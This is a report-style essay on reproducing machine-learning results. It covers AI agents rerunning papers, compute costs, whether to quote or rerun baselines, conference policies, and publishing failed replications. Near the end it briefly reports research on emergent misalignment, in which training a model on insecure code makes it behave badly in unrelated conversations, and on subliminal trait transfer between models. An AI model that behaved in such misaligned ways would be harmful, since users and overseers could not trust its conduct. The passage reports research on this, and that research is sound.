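In both benchmarks, early decisions also mattered more than persistence. In PaperBenchX, Anthropic's Fable 5 spent 37% of its time reconstructing the paper's method and writing code, more than the other models 允中 compares, and came close to the best partial score in relatively few steps. In RECLAIM, successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked each rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using much computing on it. Skipping that check was the most common agent error, occurring in 63 of the 400 runs.

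### Whether computing is still an obstacle

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that a lack of computing did not limit the agents, because the agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available to them. The pattern was clearest for the 12 papers with the largest budget, 96 H100-hours per attempt. Over 48 attempts at these papers, the agents used 6.2% of the budget, or about six H100-hours per attempt, and reproduced one result. On the papers with smaller budgets, they succeeded in 72 of 352 attempts, or 20%.

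This seems to conflict with SAI's estimates because the two projects measured different things. SAI priced a rerun of the whole paper, whereas RECLAIM required one number from the smallest experiment that supported the main claim. RECLAIM also excluded any experiment estimated to need more than 96 H100-hours, and its designers took the cheapest papers first within each budget range. At $3.30 per hour, that limit comes to about $320, while SAI's median full rerun costs $8,900. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1 alone took 427 times RECLAIM's limit.

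If an experiment needs most of its 96 hours, an agent that stops after six has not run it. The low GPU use and the one success in 48 are therefore evidence that the agents failed before they reached the compute-heavy part, not that this part was unnecessary. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are also more complex, since they more often need a full training run, while a paper that needs less compute may only require evaluating a released checkpoint. More GPU-hours would not have helped these agents, but a better agent would have used more of the hours it had.

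Even the compute budgets were uncertain, because only 20 of the 100 estimates came directly from the papers. The team had to work out the rest from the experiments described. A laboratory planning a reproduction would face the same problem, and Khandelwal's timings showed how far such estimates can be from the real running time.

GPU time already cost much more than the language model. An average RECLAIM attempt cost $12.21, 78% of which was GPU time at $2 per hour. If the agents had used their whole budgets, the average GPU bill would have been about $51. Including failures, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. These amounts are very small for a researcher checking a modest experiment, and agents remove much of the obstacle to reproducing one, provided that several attempts are acceptable and someone checks the result.

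For the most expensive results, cheap labour mainly makes computing a larger share of the total cost. Choosing the smallest experiment that supports the claim, as RECLAIM did, avoids much of the computing cost if the original paper includes a small enough one. A successful reproduction then supports the method at that size, but a researcher who wants to use the paper's largest result as a baseline still has no independent check of that figure.

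Economics is a useful comparison because some of its journals publish the code and data behind their articles. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied one automated process to 4,452 published packages of code and data from five journals. The process flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. This 78% rate is not comparable to the machine-learning rates, because a discrepancy can be much less serious than a failed result. The study does show that one automated process could work through thousands of papers whose code and data were already packaged.

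### Agent failures and paper failures

A successful reproduction is good evidence for a paper whichever agent did it, but a failure could be the fault of the paper or the agent. Some of RECLAIM's failures clearly came from the agents rather than the papers. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's installations failed because several software packages had no ready-made version for the processors in the team's cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met the same problem and, on one paper, solved it by building the package from source. A laboratory with more common processors might never have noticed the problem.

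The hardest cases to interpret are the 76 runs in which the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the published number. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, or the seed or hardware may have changed the score. The published number may also be wrong or unusually lucky. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell these causes apart because they had no human reproductions for comparison and ran each agent only once per paper. Several runs with different seeds would at least show whether the published score lies within the normal range of scores.

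Reading the papers and their released files reveals other problems. Seven RECLAIM papers give a setting that differs from the one in a released configuration file or model description. SAI found a paper whose main claimed advantage was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released checkpoint had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. For a table in another paper, a language model had scored the answers, but the released code included neither that model nor a script to calculate the figures. Four more papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn. Their results may be correct, but nobody can now repeat them exactly, however much computing is available.

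Agents can find many such problems without rerunning the experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues compared the text of 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, which they found for 87, and reported 609 discrepancies. Only eight papers had code that their auditing system could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Such a finding is stronger evidence about a paper than a failed run, because a reader can look at the cited line of code. The findings show that the record is often incomplete, though a result can still be correct when the code that produced it is missing.

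*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the same kind of evidence in a different way, by testing whether agents can find problems that people had reported in the papers' public code repositories. An agent that finds one has found an obstacle that also stopped a human, so the test depends less on the agent's skill at running experiments.

Some checks need only the paper. In a *Falsification logbook* from the ICML challenge, ProCreations rejected six claims in a few seconds by recalculating figures from the paper's tables. The paper claimed a fall of 45% in one case, but its tables gave 35%. This is a real inconsistency that takes almost no effort to find, like the exponents in the Chinchilla paper that failed to add up to 1. But ProCreations ran no model, so it did not test whether the figures in the tables are right.

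The 99.2% in the title of 程浅's article comes from a similar check of the text. A system based on GPT-5 found at least one objective error in that share of papers from leading AI conferences and journals, and more than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas. About 17% of its findings were false alarms, and it missed roughly 40% of the real errors. Many of the errors would not change a result, so the figure does not directly measure how many results a rerun would reproduce.

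People still had to settle the disputed cases in the ICML challenge. The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were wrong. Others were correct, and the problems they identified included a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by filler tokens added to make texts equally long. Several authors the organisers contacted confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers.

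## When to quote a reported figure and when to rerun

Most researchers who use an earlier paper want only the score of the method they hope to beat, whereas the participants in the ICML challenge wanted to check the whole paper. These researchers have to decide whether to quote the reported score or rerun the method to get a new one.

### What can go wrong either way

Suppose a new method scores *N* under its developer's own conditions, meaning a particular dataset, harness and compute budget. Let *B* be the score that a well-tuned baseline would reach under the same conditions. The developer wants to know *N* − *B* but does not have *B*. If *P* is the baseline's published score, quoting it gives

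*N* − *P* = (*N* − *B*) + (*B* − *P*)

The comparison is then wrong by *B* − *P*, the amount by which the change of conditions alters the baseline's score. This error can favour either method. If the developer reruns the baseline and gets *R*, the comparison becomes

*N* − *R* = (*N* − *B*) + (*B* − *R*)

Here the error is *B* − *R*, the amount by which poor tuning or mistakes in reproducing the baseline lowered the rerun's score. Apart from random variation between seeds, this error nearly always favours the new method.

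A method's developers know it best, want it to score well and often have computing that nobody else can match. A quoted baseline keeps all of these advantages and requires no new computing. However, the conditions behind it may differ from those of the new experiment in ways that the table does not show. LLaMA-65B, for example, scored 15 points lower on MMLU in one evaluation harness than in another.

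Rerunning a baseline allows it to be tested under the same conditions as the new method, but the person tuning it usually benefits if it scores poorly. This can bias even an honest comparison, because people tend to look for a bug when their own method scores poorly but accept a poor score from the baseline. The researcher may also lack the compute for a full run, and a reduced run can weaken the baseline further.

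An uneven comparison can still be conclusive if the unevenness works against the winner. If a new method beats the published score on the same data and harness with less compute, the quoted figure is enough, because the compute difference puts the new method at a disadvantage. Similarly, a method that loses to a lightly tuned rerun of the baseline has clearly lost at that budget.

### A procedure

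These steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. A researcher can stop as soon as one of them settles the comparison.

1. Check that the conditions match. Trace the figure to the paper that produced it, because later papers may have copied a weak run, as seems to have happened with the MovieLens baselines. Compare the test set, harness, prompt, number of attempts, training data and compute. The baseline's own settings count too, as Stockfish's small hash table showed in its first match against AlphaZero. If everything matches and the gap is larger than the variation between seeds, quote the figure and stop.

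2. Run the authors' checkpoint if one exists. This keeps the original tuning and scale and puts both models through the same harness. KataGo's developer could play against ELF OpenGo on a single GPU because Facebook had released the network. If the checkpoint's score agrees with the published one, the published one is safe to quote. If it does not, use the new score as the baseline and print both. A checkpoint cannot show how the old method would have done with less training, so a comparison at a smaller budget needs the remaining steps.

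3. Recover one published figure at an affordable setting before changing anything. Choose the smallest experiment in the original paper that has a score, keep the original settings, decide in advance how close is close enough, and run several seeds. The San Diego team's chip-placement results became much more convincing once its set-up had beaten Google's published figure on one chip. A miss often points to a detail absent from the paper, such as the clipping limit that DeepSeek disclosed only in its updated account of R1. It is worth writing to the authors, since Raff had far more success when they replied. If the figure still does not come out, report the miss, and present any later scores as those of this implementation.

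4. Match compute and tuning. Give both methods the same GPU-hours, including any pre-training, and try the same number of settings for each. Fix both numbers before the first run. Choose the settings again at the new scale, because unsuitable settings for small models caused much of the disagreement between the scaling laws. Someone with an interest in the outcome can send the planned configuration to the baseline's developers and ask what they would change. If an AI agent does the rerun, a person should check its logs, as the RECLAIM audit showed.

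5. Print the quoted and rerun figures side by side, with labels. Each row should give who ran the method, with how much compute, how many settings and how many seeds.

6. Limit the claim to the budget tested. Rankings can change with scale, as they did when architecture searches scored their designs after short training. Optimizer studies still disagree about whether Muon's lead over AdamW shrinks as models grow. If there is compute to spare, a second budget will show whether the gap between the methods is widening or closing.

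### An example with invented numbers

A published baseline scored 78.0 after 60 hours on 512 GPUs, or 30,720 GPU-hours. A university group with a new method has eight GPUs and can use a sixteenth of that compute per run, which is 1,920 GPU-hours, or ten days on all eight GPUs.

The baseline has no public checkpoint, but the original paper also gives a score of 66.0 for a short run of 480 GPU-hours. The group repeats the short run with the published settings and gets 65.8. It then tries eight settings for each method in runs a tenth of the full length, and trains each method at its best setting with three seeds. The ± values are standard deviations across seeds.

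| Method | Source of the figure | GPU-hours per run | Settings tried | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, short run | Quoted | 480 | Not reported | 66.0 |
| Baseline, short run | Rerun | 480 | Published settings only | 65.8 ± 0.4 |
| Baseline | Quoted | 30,720 | Not reported | 78.0 |
| Baseline | Rerun | 1,920 | 8 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| New method | This group | 1,920 | 8 | 74.0 ± 0.5 |

The table supports this sentence:

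> We used 1,920 GPU-hours per run and tried eight settings for each method. The new method scored 2.5 points higher than our rerun of the baseline. The baseline's published score, obtained with 16 times the compute, is 78.0.

It does not support this one:

> The new method outperforms the baseline.

A reader would take the second sentence to include the baseline at its best. That would be true only if the new method gained more than 4.0 points from 16 times the compute. This is quite possible, since the baseline gained 6.5, but nobody has tested it. It is equally unsupported to conclude that the new method is four points worse, because that compares runs with very different budgets. The score of 71.5 is also not evidence against the published 78.0.

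The lead of 2.5 points is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds. A poorly tuned baseline is a more serious concern. The short run reduces that concern because it shows that the group's code can match the original at one setting. If that run had scored 60 instead of 65.8, the later 71.5 would probably have been too low as well, and the lead would mean little. The weakest part of the design is that the group chose settings using shortened runs, which may favour settings that learn quickly at first.

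Even this small comparison takes about 16,000 GPU-hours if the group also runs the short check three times. That is 12 weeks on its eight GPUs, or $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A group without the time or money for this can still quote 78.0, state the difference in compute and make no claim about which method is better.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a 16-item checklist and rejects papers that leave it out. Authors should describe their processors and memory, give the compute for each run and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example in "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". Hao's survey found this information missing or understated in many papers.

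NeurIPS asks for scripts that reproduce the results of both the new method and the baselines, and for an explanation of anything left out. It also asks how hyperparameters were chosen, but no checklist item covers whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method. A paper could therefore satisfy every item and still contain an unfair comparison.

Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and one suggested reason is that error bars would take too much computation. Under the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), authors may also submit code that others cannot simply run if it needs specialized hardware. The handbook relaxes the duty to compare only for papers that appeared after 1 March 2026. Authors should compare their method with these papers as far as is feasible, and reviewers should not reject a submission because of such a comparison.

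Reviewers sometimes demand a comparison that the authors cannot afford. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences, has several rules that limit such demands, though none specifically about cost. A paper needs only "sufficient evidence for the claim that the authors are making", and reviewers may suggest further experiments but should not reject a paper for lacking them. A reviewer who thinks an extra comparison is essential must justify it. Requests to compare with a closed model are reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the claim. Authors can report reviews that ignore these rules.

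The same guidelines tell reviewers to look for baselines that weren't tuned enough for a fair comparison. Together, these rules mean that the runs a reviewer can fairly request depend on how broad the paper's claim is. The group in the example could reasonably refuse to run its method on 512 GPUs if its paper claims only to lead at 1,920 GPU-hours. If the paper claims to beat the best published result, the reviewer is right to ask for the larger run.

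CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, introduced a compulsory Compute Reporting Form in 2026. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), authors must describe their hardware but can omit details of computing costs and performance. CVPR encourages fuller answers with awards such as "CVPR Compute Transparency Champion". An award is a weak incentive for a team that would be embarrassed to disclose its costs, so the voluntary answers probably come mostly from authors with modest budgets.

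A stricter proposal, made in June 2026, would limit CVPR's best-paper awards to papers whose code and weights are released. CVPR (2026) accepted 4,089 papers, so the condition would affect few authors, though other researchers are especially likely to build on the winners. It would also exclude good work that depends on confidential data or on models that companies will not release. CVPR's *Best Papers* (2026) dates that year's awards to 5 June, so in practice the condition could apply only to later awards.

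### Whether checklists work

The best evidence on checklists comes from NeurIPS 2019, which introduced a checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. But the two measures began together and there was no comparison group, so we can't attribute the increase to the checklist. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that either measure improved the papers.

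They also left open how accurate the authors' answers were. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For some of the rest, the reviewers may not have looked. For 36% of submissions, authors judged that error bars did not apply to their work, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

Papers from NeurIPS 2025 are less encouraging. Their authors had to answer a question about compute, but RECLAIM's designers could seldom take a compute estimate directly from the paper, and Iversen and colleagues seldom found code for every result. Checklists may well have made sharing code normal, but they have not ensured that papers contain what someone needs to rerun the work.

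### Where to publish a failed reproduction

People have little reason to do careful reruns if nobody will publish them. The ML Reproducibility Challenge has tried to change this, with a first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025 and an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) welcomes confirmations, partial reproductions and failures. Authors must first have their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

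The track covers only claims published since 2025 at leading machine-learning conferences and journals, so a new study of Google's 2021 chip-placement paper would not qualify. Results that are expensive to reproduce often take longer to check than this window allows. The ML Reproducibility Challenge will present its accepted papers on 10 December 2026. Two pairs of teams studied the same original paper, so readers can compare independent attempts.

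Other venues have similar schemes. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, does not require the reproduction to succeed, but excludes authors who repeat their own work. It uses "replicability" and "reproducibility" in the senses that ACM abandoned in 2020. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, invites participants to test how strong published baselines are, including random and trivial ones.

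A failed rerun is harder to publish in the main NeurIPS programme. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for negative results, but such a result must contradict a widely held belief and come with an analysis of why it occurred. A report that a published score could not be reproduced does not qualify on its own, even though it could save other groups months of work.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. They chose this name because a fully reproducible result, such as a score from an under-tuned baseline, can still mislead. Researchers whose paper is criticized would take part in the review, to keep it fair.

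Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that conferences, unlike journals, have no regular way to retract a paper or attach a correction, so criticism ends up where few people see it. In one case, a researcher found that the baseline for a new optimizer was badly tuned. He thought the field would not value a paper about it and reported it only on Twitter. In another, a critique in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little systematic evidence about what happens to critiques.

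A critique track would also create a bad incentive, because critics gain when an old result fails, and the easiest way to make a compute-intensive method fail is to run it with too little compute. Reviewers would need to apply the same tests to a critic's rerun as to any other baseline, starting with whether the critic first reproduced a published figure. The NeurIPS track already meets part of the need, since it accepted the critique of min-p, which three of the proposal's authors wrote.

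López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca propose a different reward, a badge that a journal or conference would add to a published paper when an outside team confirms its results. There would be one badge for work that uses the authors' code and another for an independent reimplementation. Peer reviewers would check each report, and only the first two successful reports would earn badges, to spread effort over more papers. Partial attempts would earn no badge. This protects the badge's meaning, but it leaves cluster-scale papers almost permanently without one, because most outsiders can afford only a partial attempt. A badge that stated the budget at which the results were tested would suit such papers better.

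### What authors of expensive work can release

If few people can repeat a training run, its authors can provide other ways to check the results. NeurIPS does not require code, but it requires "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" and mentions checkpoints and access to a hosted model as options.

| What the authors release | What outsiders can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
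| Final checkpoint | The score, in any harness | Whether the training method produces it |
| Training logs and earlier checkpoints | Whether training was stable and had levelled off | Whether a new run would behave the same way |
| Settings and results of every run | Formulas and conclusions drawn from the runs | Faults that affected all the runs |
| Small version with a published score | Whether someone else's set-up follows the method correctly | The full-scale score |
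| Access for outside testers | The performance of a private model, or of any method on private data | Whatever the owner does not let them test |

The weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a table of the roughly 400 runs behind the Chinchilla law would fit in a small text file. If DeepMind had published that table, nobody would have needed to recover the data from a plot. For people who need a baseline, a small version of the experiment may be the most useful release, because they can reproduce its reported result before they change anything. Many authors have already run small experiments and would only have to report them properly.

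A company can give testers access without releasing anything confidential. Google, for example, could run other people's placement programs on its TPU blocks and publish only ratios. Outsiders would still have to trust Google to run the programs properly, unless it let a neutral tester supervise.

Authors also need to consider where they put the material. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and benchmark results, disappeared in mid-2025. López-Moreno and colleagues report that some of its benchmark tables and links to independent code cannot be fully recovered. NeurIPS recommends that authors in its reproducibility track deposit code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

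Pineau and colleagues list the usual objections to sharing data and code. Data may be confidential, in which case authors can add results on a public dataset. Companies may want to protect their software, although many industry authors did provide code by the final deadline in 2019. Shared code can also spread mistakes, which is a good reason to value reimplementations as well. Finally, code may be useless to people who cannot afford to run it. Pineau and colleagues reply that others reproduced even AlphaGo within months, citing ELF OpenGo, but ELF OpenGo itself needed a large cluster. A better reply is that readers can find undocumented settings in the code without running it.

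Unlike a figure that takes a cluster to reproduce, a machine-checked proof found by an unreleased AI model can usually be checked on an ordinary computer. The proof is a file in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Nobody outside the company can repeat the search that found the proof, but anyone can download the file and run the checker. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem and that the proof adds no unusual assumptions. They can then accept the proof without knowing how the model found it or how much compute it used.

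Most machine-learning results have no such certificate. A checkpoint comes closest, but outsiders can use it to verify only a score, not the training method behind it. Likewise, if a company says that its model solves such problems often, or with little compute, outsiders would need the failed attempts and the logs as well as the proof to check the claim.

### Replication in AI safety research

AI safety researchers debate why they publish so few reproductions, which they usually call replications. Suggested explanations include a lack of dedicated funding, low status and poor coordination. Some researchers hope that a young field can adopt better habits than older sciences did. These are individual views, and none includes a measured rate of success or failure.

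Researchers also differ over which kind of reproduction is worth the effort. Many safety papers come with code, and rerunning it is usually straightforward. One researcher who had reimplemented earlier experiments on the inner workings of models argued that rewriting the code is more valuable, because it exposes bugs and poor design choices that a rerun would repeat, and thought that many safety papers contain important errors of this kind. But reimplementation takes a long time and brings little credit, and this researcher's work was worthwhile mainly because the code also went into a software library.

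Compute is often not the obstacle to rerunning an experiment. One person reproduced parts of a paper on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output, in three hours on the day it came out. The same person had also repeated an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in other conversations. The bad behaviour still appeared after they removed every training example that used a command giving all users full access to a file. This rules out one simple explanation for the original result, but the finding appeared only in a Twitter comment, where later researchers could easily miss it.

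Suggested remedies include cash bounties, training workshops where newcomers use coding agents to reproduce a recent paper, and tutorials that let people run experiments on remotely hosted models. These would help most with work on open models. When a company reports how its unreleased model behaved in a safety test, outsiders cannot rerun the test unless the company gives them access.
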